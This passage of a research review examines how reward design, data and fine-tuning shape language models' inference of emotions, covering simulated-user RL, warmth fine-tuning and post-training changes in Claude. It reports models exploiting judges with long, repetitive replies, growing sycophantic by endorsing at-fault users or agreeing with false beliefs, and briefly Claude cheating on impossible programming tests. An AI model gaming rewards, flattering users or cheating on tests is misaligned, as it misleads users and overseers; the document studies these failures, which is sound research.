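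Models also learn to write replies that score well with a judge but don't suit the conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word and keep reaffirming what the other speaker had said. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found new ways to exploit the judge. These methods worked less well on a stronger judge, which the researchers lacked the resources to use for training. *Echo-N1* (2025) found that comparing replies with a reference answer, and giving all-or-nothing rewards, made an empathy reward harder to exploit.

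### A simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the mood of a simulated user as the reward. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, played characters, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model in training, DeepSeek-V3 estimated how the reply made the character feel, updated a mood score between 0 and 100, and wrote the character's next message. The conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the mood score fell to zero. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

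The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user, the user's average final mood rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chit-chat, which the training did not include, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, well below Gemini's 83.3. The model's score on a mathematics test barely changed.

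These results are for a version that wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, the same method reached 61.7, even though Wang and colleagues report that models trained this way tended to settle on generic replies such as "I'm here for you". A model that tends to offer generic sympathy could therefore achieve about three quarters of the improvement. The generic phrases can't explain all of that gain, because this model also became better at practical suggestions.

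In the reasoning step, the model can work out what a character is hiding. With this step, the model used what the researchers call deep empathy about eight times as often by the end of training. However, this category includes restating someone's problem as well as understanding their hidden intention, and DeepSeek-V3 did the classifying.

Inferring emotions should matter most with people who hide their feelings, but they may also be the hardest people to learn from. Wang and colleagues built a stricter simulator whose characters revealed less and accepted fewer of the model's approaches. The model trained with it scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark and 44.7 on a harder one that used the strict simulator, while the model trained with the ordinary simulator scored 79.2 and 59.6. The researchers suggest that strict characters give too little useful feedback early in training, when nearly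 everything the model tries goes badly.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* by choosing which characters the model practised with. They varied how readily the characters disclosed things, how upset they were and how much they trusted the model, without telling the model any of this. They then concentrated training on the combinations where about half of the attempts succeeded. Qwen3-8B scored 53.9 on the mood benchmark before training, 72.0 after their rerun of RLVER and 79.2 after their own method. Three raters who didn't know which model had produced each conversation gave the three versions 2.3, 3.0 and 3.5 out of 4.

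Wei and colleagues chose an example to show the difference, in which an illustrator's partner belittles her work. She wants recognition but doesn't say so. The RLVER model agreed with her harshest remarks about him, and her mood fell from 40 to 10. The newer model spoke about the effort and identity she had put into her art, and her mood rose to 98. Agreeing with the anger she expressed did worse here than responding to her unstated wish for recognition.

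A reward that arrives only at the end also makes it hard to tell which reply helped. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a simulated user's negative emotion and willingness to engage after every turn. It used the changes between turns to distribute credit within a conversation, while the final state still determined the overall reward. The trained model scored +22.4 on a scale where 0 means no change in the user's state, but −4.9 without the turn-by-turn credit. *MICA* (2026) also rewards the change at each turn, so a poor reply to an already cheerful user earns nothing. These conversations last only a few minutes, whereas the man's verdict a week later would depend on many things besides the chatbot's replies. That verdict rewards inference more than his immediate rating does, but a model would probably need far more examples to learn from it.

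The best reply can also change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that someone may need reassurance first, then understanding, then advice, but most judges apply the same criteria throughout. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) shifts the balance between emotional and cognitive rewards as a simulated user's needs change. Sympathy that worked in the first turn should therefore receive a lower reward by the fifth.

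### Learning the simulator's rules

Wang and colleagues call their emotion rewards "verifiable" because the simulator follows explicit steps to derive each change in a character's mood from the character's profile and the conversation. This check is weaker than checking a mathematics answer, because it can confirm that a score follows from DeepSeek-V3's account of a fictional person but doesn't measure any real person's feelings. If DeepSeek-V3 reliably improves the character's mood when the model restates the character's complaint, training will teach the model to restate complaints, even if people find this irritating.

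A model can rank higher when it also simulates the user. Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 models using two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. With these cases left out, the two rankings correlated closely (0.93), and they also agreed fairly well with more than 4,000 human comparisons (0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

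Most of what Qwen3-8B learned in training carried over to a new simulator. Its score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 with the simulator used in training, and from −23.7 to +16.6 with the other one, about 90% as much. The trained model's scores dropped most between simulators in scenes about comforting someone or building rapport, where standards of warmth may differ. But both simulators used the same written profiles and targets, and both are language models that learned about emotions largely from text, so they could make the same mistakes about how people react. The human comparisons don't rule this out, because they covered the 15 original models rather than the newly trained one.

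*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained models to carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the simulator's behaviour varied little, the training reward stayed high while performance with other simulators got worse. Making the same simulator more random largely prevented this. Variety makes it harder for a model to exploit one simulator's habits, but it can't correct an error that all the simulated users share.

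These evaluations all measure conversations rather than activations. Qwen's pretraining data already included a great deal of text about distress, so higher mood scores could mean that the reward trained the model either to use a representation it already had or to follow better rules for choosing phrases.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

In RLVER's training set, 24.6% of the characters privately want someone to tell them they did nothing wrong. A model could try to identify them and endorse only their side of the story, or it could endorse everyone more readily. Suppose that endorsing a character raises the final mood by 40 points if the character wants validation and lowers it by 10 otherwise. A model that can't tell who wants validation would then achieve a higher average final mood by endorsing everyone if more than 20% of characters want it.

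Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures containing between 0% and 50% validation-seekers. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using the community's verdict as the answer. The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this rate, and each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

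After training, the models endorsed both at-fault and blameless posters more often, but they could still tell them apart about as well as before. Training had therefore lowered their threshold for endorsement without weakening their judgment of fault. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 points, only slightly less than the 13-point rise for those who made no such request.

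Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier could identify a character's goal from their first message with only 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The models also rarely challenged a character, so training seldom had a chance to reward it. When the researchers stated the goal during training, the models endorsed people who said they wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed people with other goals less often than the original model did. When the goals were hidden, the same reward instead produced one lower threshold for endorsing anyone.

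Knowing what someone wants didn't make the models more honest with them. A model that correctly infers that the man is ashamed of missing his father's operation might respond by telling him he did nothing wrong. Standard empathy tests probably wouldn't reveal this problem, since Zhang and colleagues found no relation between the share of validation-seekers and scores on one such test, EQ-Bench 3.

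### Training models to sound warm

Developers can also train for warmth directly, by fine-tuning a model on warm replies. This clearly rewards an expression regardless of its effect on anyone, though it isn't reinforcement learning. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer. They told it to add empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping the facts unchanged, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

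The researchers fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with known answers. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

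Warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models, and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

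Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Prompting models to be warm, without fine-tuning, had an effect similar to that of warm fine-tuning, but weaker and less consistent.

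Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the cause. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and added a control with the original replies, neither warmed nor cooled. Llama-8B's accuracy on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% after training on either the original or the warm replies. On a mathematics test, its accuracy fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. They attribute most of the loss of accuracy to the difference between the training conversations and the test questions.

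The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), which may be easier to damage. The cold control was run on larger models, and it is hard to see why the conversations alone would harm the warm versions of those models but not the cold ones. Shi and colleagues are right, though, that cold replies aren't a neutral baseline, since directness might improve accuracy by itself. Their own test of agreement with users leaves little room to detect an effect, because the original models already gave the agreeable answer more than 90% of the time.

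They also question the formula that Ibrahim and colleagues used to measure warmth. It matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But in a separate check by Ibrahim and colleagues, people confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer, so the models had learned the style. When Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an empathy reward, empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell, which fits the concern about rewarding empathy alone. That result comes from one training run of one model.

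Neither study measured activations, so it is still unknown how warm training changes a network internally. The larger effect of sadness shows that the models' answers depended on the user's emotional language. But the users stated their sadness in plain words, so the models could have learned a shortcut, such as agreeing with people who say they feel down. They might also have represented the sadness well but learned the wrong response to it. A first step would be to replace the statement of sadness with text that implies it without naming it, such as a mention of the second plate still on the table, and see whether errors rise as much.

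Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the habit may come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who prefer warmth to correctness. Models not fine-tuned specifically for this purpose show something similar. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found that six commercial models endorsed users' premature decisions more strongly when the users expressed distress. Their average endorsement rating rose from 27.9 to 41.8, although Claude Opus showed no significant change. A distressed person may need advice to wait more than a calm one does, so the models' sensitivity to distress seems to have made their advice worse.

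### Working with a partner

Research on multi-agent learning, in which several agents act in the same environment, has long dealt with partners whose goals and beliefs are hidden. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict what other artificial agents would do. The network summarised records of an agent's past behaviour as a vector, then used the vector to predict the agent's actions in a new scene. The network's parameters stored knowledge common to all the agents, while the vector described what was particular to the agent being observed.

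A fixed rule would have done poorly because agents with different goals could act differently in the same scene. Some agents could see only part of their surroundings, and the network learned to predict their actions when they were wrong about the rest. Nobody had labelled the agents' goals or false beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that the network could generalise to kinds of agent it hadn't seen, but needed a large amount of training data. The agents lived in simple grid-like worlds and had no emotions, so the experiment is a precedent for inferring hidden states in general.

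The network only predicted others and didn't have to cooperate with them. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses a similar network to infer what teammates intend, so that an agent can plan around them. Acting can require less information than predicting. Suppose a seller can make a fair offer or a greedy one. Everyone accepts the fair offer, which earns 50. The greedy offer earns 70 from calm buyers and nothing from buyers who are still angry about the last deal. If half of the buyers are angry, always being fair earns 50 on average, always being greedy earns 35, and adapting to each buyer's mood earns 60. If the greedy offer earned only 45 from calm buyers, the fair one would be best for everyone. The seller could then ignore the buyers' moods, but predicting how they respond to greedy offers would still require knowing those moods.

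A fixed policy can also be enough when the partner adapts to it. If people learn that a chatbot never notices hidden distress, some will start to say openly that they are upset, and the chatbot will do better without inferring any more than before. A model is under more pressure to infer its partners' states when it trains with partners who vary, partly hide those states and don't adjust to the model. This only works if the states affect which action is best and the partners' behaviour gives some clue to them.

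*ZenGen* (2026) combined three methods of social training for language models: fine-tuning, learning from another model's feedback on the trained model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with written scoring criteria. One of the resulting models had the highest average score among those compared on five tests of social reasoning. *ZenGen* also warns that scoring only the outcome of a conversation can reward a model for being agreeable or cautious when it has misunderstood the people involved. To make this less likely, the paper's benchmark includes several questions about the same scenario and varies whose point of view the model must take. The best of 20 models answered 72% correctly. Even a model that answers such questions well may still give stock sympathy in conversation if its reward requires nothing more.

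## Choosing the data and the order of training

Developers who want a network to track emotions can change its training data as well as its reward. The extra loss from ignoring an emotion, *I*(*Y*; *E* | *S*), depends on how the emotion, the surface cues and the outcome are related in the data. Training on text with less reliable cues can increase this loss without any change to the objective.

### What the data should contain

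On the helpline, only angry customers wrote "furious". Suppose a fifth of the calm customers start writing it too, because they have heard it speeds up refunds. The extra loss from relying on the word then rises from 0.20 to 0.31 bits per customer, because some calm customers now use the word and some angry ones still don't.

Failing to represent a hidden emotion can also raise a network's loss, provided that the text contains other evidence of the emotion. For example, a man in a story might joke with his colleagues all morning and then sit alone in his car for an hour. If the story has mentioned a letter from his bank, a network can better predict the hour in the car by inferring that he is worried. Without any hint of his worry, even the best predictor would give that hour a low probability.

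It also helps if the same event affects people differently in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that a poor exam result might make one student sad and another determined, if she sees it as a chance to improve. A network that only links bad results to sadness won't predict that the determined student will sign up for extra classes. To predict that, it has to combine the result with what she wants.

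An emotion's consequences are most useful for training when they appear long after its expression has stopped. In another of their examples, someone who is still angry with a colleague may later refuse to help him. If the two have been polite to each other for three chapters, the words just before the refusal give no clue, so a network has to use the original quarrel to predict the refusal. However, developers train networks on pieces of text of limited length, and a piece that starts after the quarrel can't reward this. A story also can't reward it if the narrator mentions, just before the refusal, that she is still angry.

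### Editing film reviews

An early attempt to make cues less reliable dealt with opinions rather than emotions. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. The resulting dataset contained 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews.

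Pairing each review with an edited copy that reverses its opinion makes irrelevant words useless as cues. Suppose 70 of the 100 reviews that mention "horror" are unfavourable. Workers reverse the opinions but leave the genre alone, so the edited copies include 70 favourable reviews and 30 unfavourable ones. Over all 200 reviews, "horror" no longer predicts the opinion.

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on either 3,400 original reviews or 3,400 reviews of which half had been edited. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers: one that used only word counts, a recurrent network trained only on these reviews, and BERT, which had been pretrained on a large amount of other text.

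| Classifier | Training reviews | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Word counts | Half edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| Recurrent network | Original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Recurrent network | Half edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| BERT | Original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

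Training on the edited reviews helped in 14 of 15 tests on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets (five classifiers on each). BERT had the least to gain, since it was fairly accurate on edited reviews even without training on any. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the misleading patterns may not have held in BERT's much larger pretraining data.

These are improvements in scores, and only the classifiers based on word counts provide direct evidence of a change in what was learned. "Horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest cues for classifiers trained on either original or edited reviews, but not for those trained on both. But a classifier that adds up word counts can't represent an opinion in the sense that matters here. BERT might be able to, but accuracy is the only evidence of a change in what it learned. BERT could also tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the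 editing left traces that a network might use.

### What the edits leave alone

*PairCFR* (2024) cites several later studies in which training on edited pairs didn't always help with new kinds of data. One reason, as Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that the pairs make every unedited word look irrelevant, including words that matter.

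In an example from Joshi and He, a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the statement "the two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A network trained on such pairs learns to check the verb, so it may miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three", which a network trained on ordinary examples might have detected. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, editing too small a part of the valid evidence can be worse than not editing at all.

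They found the same problem in practice when they trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a second network trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 74.9%. On edits involving negation, the first network scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset.

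Careless editing could teach the network to ignore the situation and rely on emotion words. Suppose editors turn angry complaints into calm ones by replacing "I'm furious" with "I'm happy to wait", but leave in "this is my third letter". The third letter then appears equally often with both labels, so only the emotion words distinguish the two. Editors should also make pairs in which the emotion words stay the same and the situation changes, as in the Tylenol prompts that differ only in the dose.

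Language models can now write the edits in large numbers. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a model to change the kinds of word that most affect the label, which for emotions might often be the emotion words themselves. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro prove in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) that edits can fail to remove a shortcut if the editor guesses the most likely context for each text. For example, an editor asked for a happy version of a funeral scene might turn it into a wedding, which would leave the network with no examples of people laughing at funerals.

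*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) argues that, for sentiment, testing on another collection of real text is generally more informative than testing on edited reviews. On that kind of real text, training on the edited reviews improved BERT's accuracy by about 4 to 5 percentage points, which is useful but much less than the 9-point gain on edited reviews.

### Events described by the people who lived them

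"The tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away" both report a death, but the writer is probably relieved in the first case and sad in the second. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) uses this pair to explain why a network might need information about appraisals. For the paper's dataset, crowd-enVENT, people described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, then rated the event on 21 appraisals, such as how much control they had and whether it helped them reach their goals. Five readers then tried to work out the writer's emotion and appraisals for each of 1,200 of the 6,600 descriptions.

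Because the labels come from the writers, they can differ from what an observer would infer. One person was proud of having put together a funeral service for an aunt, but all five readers chose sadness. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (Klinger, 2023) explains the difference by appraisals, since pride goes with being in control of the situation and sadness with not being in control. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) also recommends getting both emotion and appraisal labels from the person who experienced the event, where possible. Even then, a one-sentence description may not contain enough evidence for any network to infer pride.

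Troiano and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to predict the writer's emotion. It scored 0.59 from the text alone on F1, which balances missed examples against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Adding the writers' own appraisals raised this only to 0.61. A network given the appraisals without the text scored at most 0.35, compared with 0.08 for random guessing.

The writers' appraisals helped with some emotions more than others. The score for guilt rose from 0.48 to 0.58, but the score for surprise fell from 0.53 to 0.49. In Klinger's example, "His toenails were massive", the network without appraisals chose pride, apparently because it associated "massive" with achievements. With appraisals, it correctly chose disgust.

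The researchers also tried appraisals that another network had predicted from the text, which raised the overall score to 0.60. These predictions can't contain any information about the writer that isn't already in the text, so the gain of 0.01, if it is real, must come from making that information easier to use. An earlier project, which used readers' appraisals instead of writers', found no improvement in emotion prediction.

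The text-only network did slightly better than the readers, who scored 0.56, but this doesn't show that it understood people better. It recognised 75% of the descriptions written about trust, while the readers recognised 36%. Unlike the readers, the network had trained on thousands of answers to the same request, so it could learn what people tend to write when asked about trust.

These scores don't show whether training on appraisal labels changes a network's representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses crowd-enVENT to study how language models infer emotions. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would have to train the same network with and without them and compare the two versions' activations.

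### Concealment and consequences

The video questions from Li and colleagues cover the causes, concealment and consequences of emotions. GPT-5 scored 77 out of 100 for explaining what caused an emotion, but 54 for predicting its effects. It was better at predicting what the emotion led someone to believe or intend (61) than what it led them to do (47). Networks might therefore have the most to learn from data about consequences.

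So far, these questions have been used only for testing. The researchers' system uses existing models with new prompts and no further training, so its higher scores don't show what training on such data would do. The questions also don't cover how one emotional episode affects the next, as with the colleague who refuses to help days after a quarrel. Wang and Zhou's planned dataset on hidden emotions would come closer to covering such cases, because they suggest recording people before, during and after an interaction.

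The collection of clips is also tiny by the standards of pretraining, and using models to annotate more would be risky. When Li and colleagues checked a baseline model's accounts of whole episodes, they found that 17% of its statements about effects described things that hadn't happened in the clip. A network trained on such annotations would learn the annotating model's predictions of what people would do.

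### Easy conversations first

The order of training can't change the best possible score on a dataset, so it can't make information about an emotion necessary. But it can affect whether training finds a solution that uses that information. For instance, Lampinen and colleagues made an easy feature less dominant by training networks on the hard one first.

Most work on emotion recognition in conversation instead trains on easy examples first. Such a planned order is called a curriculum. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Curriculum Learning for Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, treat a conversation as harder if the emotion shifts more often from line to line, and train on the easier conversations first. They also gradually teach the network to separate similar emotions. The method improved the scores of a wide range of existing models on four datasets. *Long-Short Distance Graph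 Neural Networks and Improved Curriculum Learning for Emotion Recognition* (2025) applies a curriculum to text, sound and video together.

A network trained first on stable conversations may come to depend on repeating the previous line's emotion, which labels most lines correctly if everyone stays angry throughout. This shortcut fails when the emotion shifts, as when someone reads a message on her phone and goes quiet. The early conversations could also help, by teaching the network what anger usually sounds like before it has to notice a change. Overall scores could rise in either case, so comparing accuracy on the lines just after a shift, with and without the curriculum, would be more informative.

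*ERNetCL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses all the examples from the start but gives the difficult ones less weight in the loss, then raises their weight as training continues. A difficult example with a loss of 3.0 and a starting weight of 0.2, for instance, initially adds only 0.6 to the total. But the difficult examples include mislabelled ones, so any benefit could come from giving bad labels less weight over training as a whole rather than from the order. Researchers could check by giving the same examples a low weight at the end of training instead of the beginning.

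### Adding data late in pretraining

Data that a network sees near the end of pretraining might have a strong effect because little training follows to overwrite it, or a weak effect because the network already has cues that work well enough. The studies of emotion and personality vectors during pretraining can't show which is the case, because they followed models without varying the data.

A direct test would be to take two copies of a partly trained model and train one of them on extra stories about hidden emotions. Both copies would then train on the same ordinary text. If the difference between them disappeared, the extra stories would have had only a temporary effect.

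Sofroniew and colleagues propose including more examples of healthy emotional regulation in pretraining data. They reason that developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. They studied a finished model, so they didn't test this proposal, and nobody else appears to have published a direct test.

Claude's reasoning stayed composed when it cheated at programming while steered with the "desperate" vector. Training on stories in which people under pressure merely sound calm could reinforce this pattern. A better example would be a story about a programmer who is afraid of missing a deadline, realises that the tests are impossible and tells the client so.

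Researchers could test what such stories change by giving impossible programming tasks to models trained with and without them. If the "desperate" vector were just as active but the model cheated less, the stories would have changed how it acts on desperation. If the vector were less active, the model might be assessing the situation differently. If the model sounded calmer but cheated just as much, it would have learned only the expression. They should also check how well the model predicts people who regulate their emotions badly, because a model that expects everyone to cope would misjudge many users.

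### Two corpora that differ in one respect

None of this evidence isolates the effect of unreliable expression. To do that, researchers could train identical networks on collections of stories that differ only in how reliably people's expressions reveal their emotions.

In a simple version, half of the main characters are angry with their employer and half are calm. The stories never name the emotion. Each describes a situation from which a careful reader could infer it, then says whether the character shouts or speaks gently. Later, 80% of the angry characters and 10% of the calm ones resign. In the corpus where expression is most reliable, all the angry characters shout and none of the calm ones do. To make expression less reliable, researchers swap the expressions of some angry and calm characters. This changes which stories contain shouting but not how many do.

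The table shows how many bits per story a network can save by inferring the emotion from the situation. The baseline for predicting the resignation is a network that uses only the character's expression, and the baseline for predicting the expression is a network that uses only the fact that half of the characters shout.

| Characters whose expression matches their emotion | Saved on the resignation | Saved on the expression |
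|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0 |

When expressions match emotions less reliably, knowing the emotion helps more in predicting who resigns. But if expressions never matched emotions, knowing the emotion would again add nothing to the prediction, because shouting would reliably indicate calm.

A language model has to predict the shouting as well as the resignation, and the shouting is easier to predict from the situation when characters are honest. When the reductions in loss on both are added together, as in the last column, the honest corpus rewards inferring emotions most. An experiment that trained networks on every word could therefore find the opposite of what researchers expected. They could avoid this by counting only the loss on the resignation. Training on every word would also be worth trying, because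 it would show whether ordinary stories, in which people react openly to what has happened, teach networks to infer emotions just as well.

The networks should start from scratch, because a pretrained model would already have learned about anger. They should have the same architecture and train on the same number of stories, and researchers should repeat the training several times with different starting values. The test stories should use kinds of situation that don't appear in training. If the training stories involve unpaid wages and broken promises, the test could involve a manager who takes credit for someone's work.

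Some test stories would leave out any expression of emotion. In others, every character would speak gently, and only the situation would show who was angry. The test also needs stories with honest expressions, to catch a network that has learned to treat every expression as false. A network that succeeded on the concealed cases would be predicting better, but it could still be using a separate rule for each kind of situation.

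To look for a shared representation of anger, researchers could train a probe for anger on some situations, test it on others, and remove the direction it found. If removing that direction damaged predictions of resignation much more in the network trained on the 70% corpus than in the one trained on the honest corpus, that would be strong evidence that unreliable expression had made the network depend on a representation of anger. If both networks depended on the direction equally, unreliable expression would not have been necessary to produce that dependence.

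The same stories could also test the effect of order. One network would read the stories with honest expressions first, another would read the misleading ones first, and a third would read them mixed together. If the network that started with honest expressions did worst on concealed anger, researchers could continue training all three on the mixture to find out whether the easy cue had prevented that network from learning to represent the emotion or had only delayed it.

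## What fine-tuning keeps, changes and hides

The networks in that experiment would train only on stories. Most language models that people use also go through post-training, which has a different objective. A base model may track a customer's anger because it helps predict what she writes next. Developers reward a helpline assistant for polite, accurate replies, and a model may be able to write those without representing her anger. If it can, post-training doesn't reward it for keeping that representation.

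### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a base model represents anger, and a company fine-tunes the model to answer complaints. Fine-tuning can leave the representation working as before, or destroy it. It can also keep the representation but make it active in different situations, such as when a customer asks for help with fraud. Or the representation can stay but lose its influence on the wording, so that the model writes the same polite sentences whether or not the representation is active.

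A polite reply to a furious customer is compatible with all four outcomes. This is why experiments that look only at replies, such as the one on training models to sound warm, can't say what happened inside. Researchers need several measurements of the activations, before and after fine-tuning:

| Outcome | New probe for anger | Activity on the same messages | Effect of adding or removing the pattern |
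|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before | Succeeds | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Active in different situations | Succeeds | Changed | Largely unchanged |
| Cut off from expression | Succeeds | Changed or unchanged | Alters choices but not wording |
| Lost | Fails | Nothing left to measure | None |

A leftover pattern that alters neither choices nor wording no longer counts as a representation in the strict sense. The hardest outcome to establish is that fine-tuning has erased a representation, because a probe can also fail when the information has taken a form it can't read. Another check is to teach the fine-tuned model about anger again. If it learns much faster than a similar network that never represented anger, some of the original representation probably survived.

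Researchers who reuse a probe from before fine-tuning can easily conclude that a model has lost information about emotion when it now represents that information differently. In a simplified example where activations have only two numbers, angry messages produce (2, 0) in the base model and calm ones produce (0, 0), and a probe classifies a message as angry when the first number is above 1. If fine-tuning moves the information to the second number, angry messages produce (0, 2). The old probe then classifies every message as calm, although a new probe would separate them perfectly. If fine-tuning instead adds 1.5 to the first number for every message, the old probe classifies them all as angry, although the difference between angry and calm messages has not changed.

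Fine-tuning may also leave a pattern for anger in the early layers while the later layers stop using it. The old probe would still detect the pattern as accurately as before and miss the change. A new probe can find some other pattern that predicts the labels, so its success doesn't show that the original representation survived.

### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They gave both models neutral questions and emotionally charged ones, such as how Claude feels about the possibility that Anthropic will stop offering it. They then measured how active each emotion vector was at the last token before the reply.

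The two models had similar patterns of activity across the vectors, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts (about 69% shared variance) and 0.67 on challenging ones (about 45%). Post-training made vectors for subdued emotions, including "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", more active. It made vectors for outgoing emotions less active, whether pleasant ("playful", "exuberant") or unpleasant ("spiteful", "obstinate").

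The changes followed nearly the same pattern for both kinds of prompt (a correlation of 0.90), though they were somewhat larger for the challenging ones. Post-training therefore seems to have shifted Claude's tone generally, more than it taught Claude new reactions to particular situations.

The shift showed in how the two models replied to a user who had stopped talking to most people because nobody understood them as Claude did. The vectors for "empathetic" and "loving" were very active in both models, and both replies expressed concern. But the base model's reply said it was honoured by the user's trust and talked of keeping their "special connection", while the finished model's reply called the isolation a warning sign. When a user told Claude that it was basically perfect, the base model's reply sounded flattered, and the finished model's reply said the praise made it uncomfortable.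 Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against flattery and against hostility may both have contributed to the shift.

These measurements come from just before Claude's reply, where its emotion vectors mostly reflect the reply it is about to give. The differences between the two models also grew in the later layers. So post-training may have changed the tone of Claude's replies while hardly changing how it represents the user's emotion. Comparing the models at the end of the user's message would help to test this.

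The comparison is also limited because the researchers used the same emotion vectors for both models. They assumed that the vectors keep their meaning through post-training, citing Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude's representations are stable. The high correlations support this to some extent, since vectors that meant nothing in the base model would be unlikely to produce them. But if the base model represented "brooding" in a slightly different direction, the vector would have picked up only part of its activity, and post-training would seem to have increased brooding when it had only changed the direction. This doesn't easily explain why "exuberant" became less active. Extracting separate vectors from the base model and comparing their directions with the original ones would show whether the directions changed.

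It is also unclear what a change in these vectors means. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic's published results on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, fit two hypotheses. The vectors may track emotions that drive the model's behaviour, or they may be a simplified projection of a richer representation of the situation onto human emotion concepts. On the second hypothesis, a more active "gloomy" vector could mean that post-training taught Claude to treat praise as a situation that calls for honesty, and that this looks like gloom when researchers measure it with emotion vectors.

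The base and finished models ranked the same list of activities by preference in much the same way, except that the finished model consistently ranked unsafe and misaligned ones lower. So the best reading of Claude's case is that the representations stayed and post-training changed how active they are, though nobody measured their directions.

### Pairs of open models

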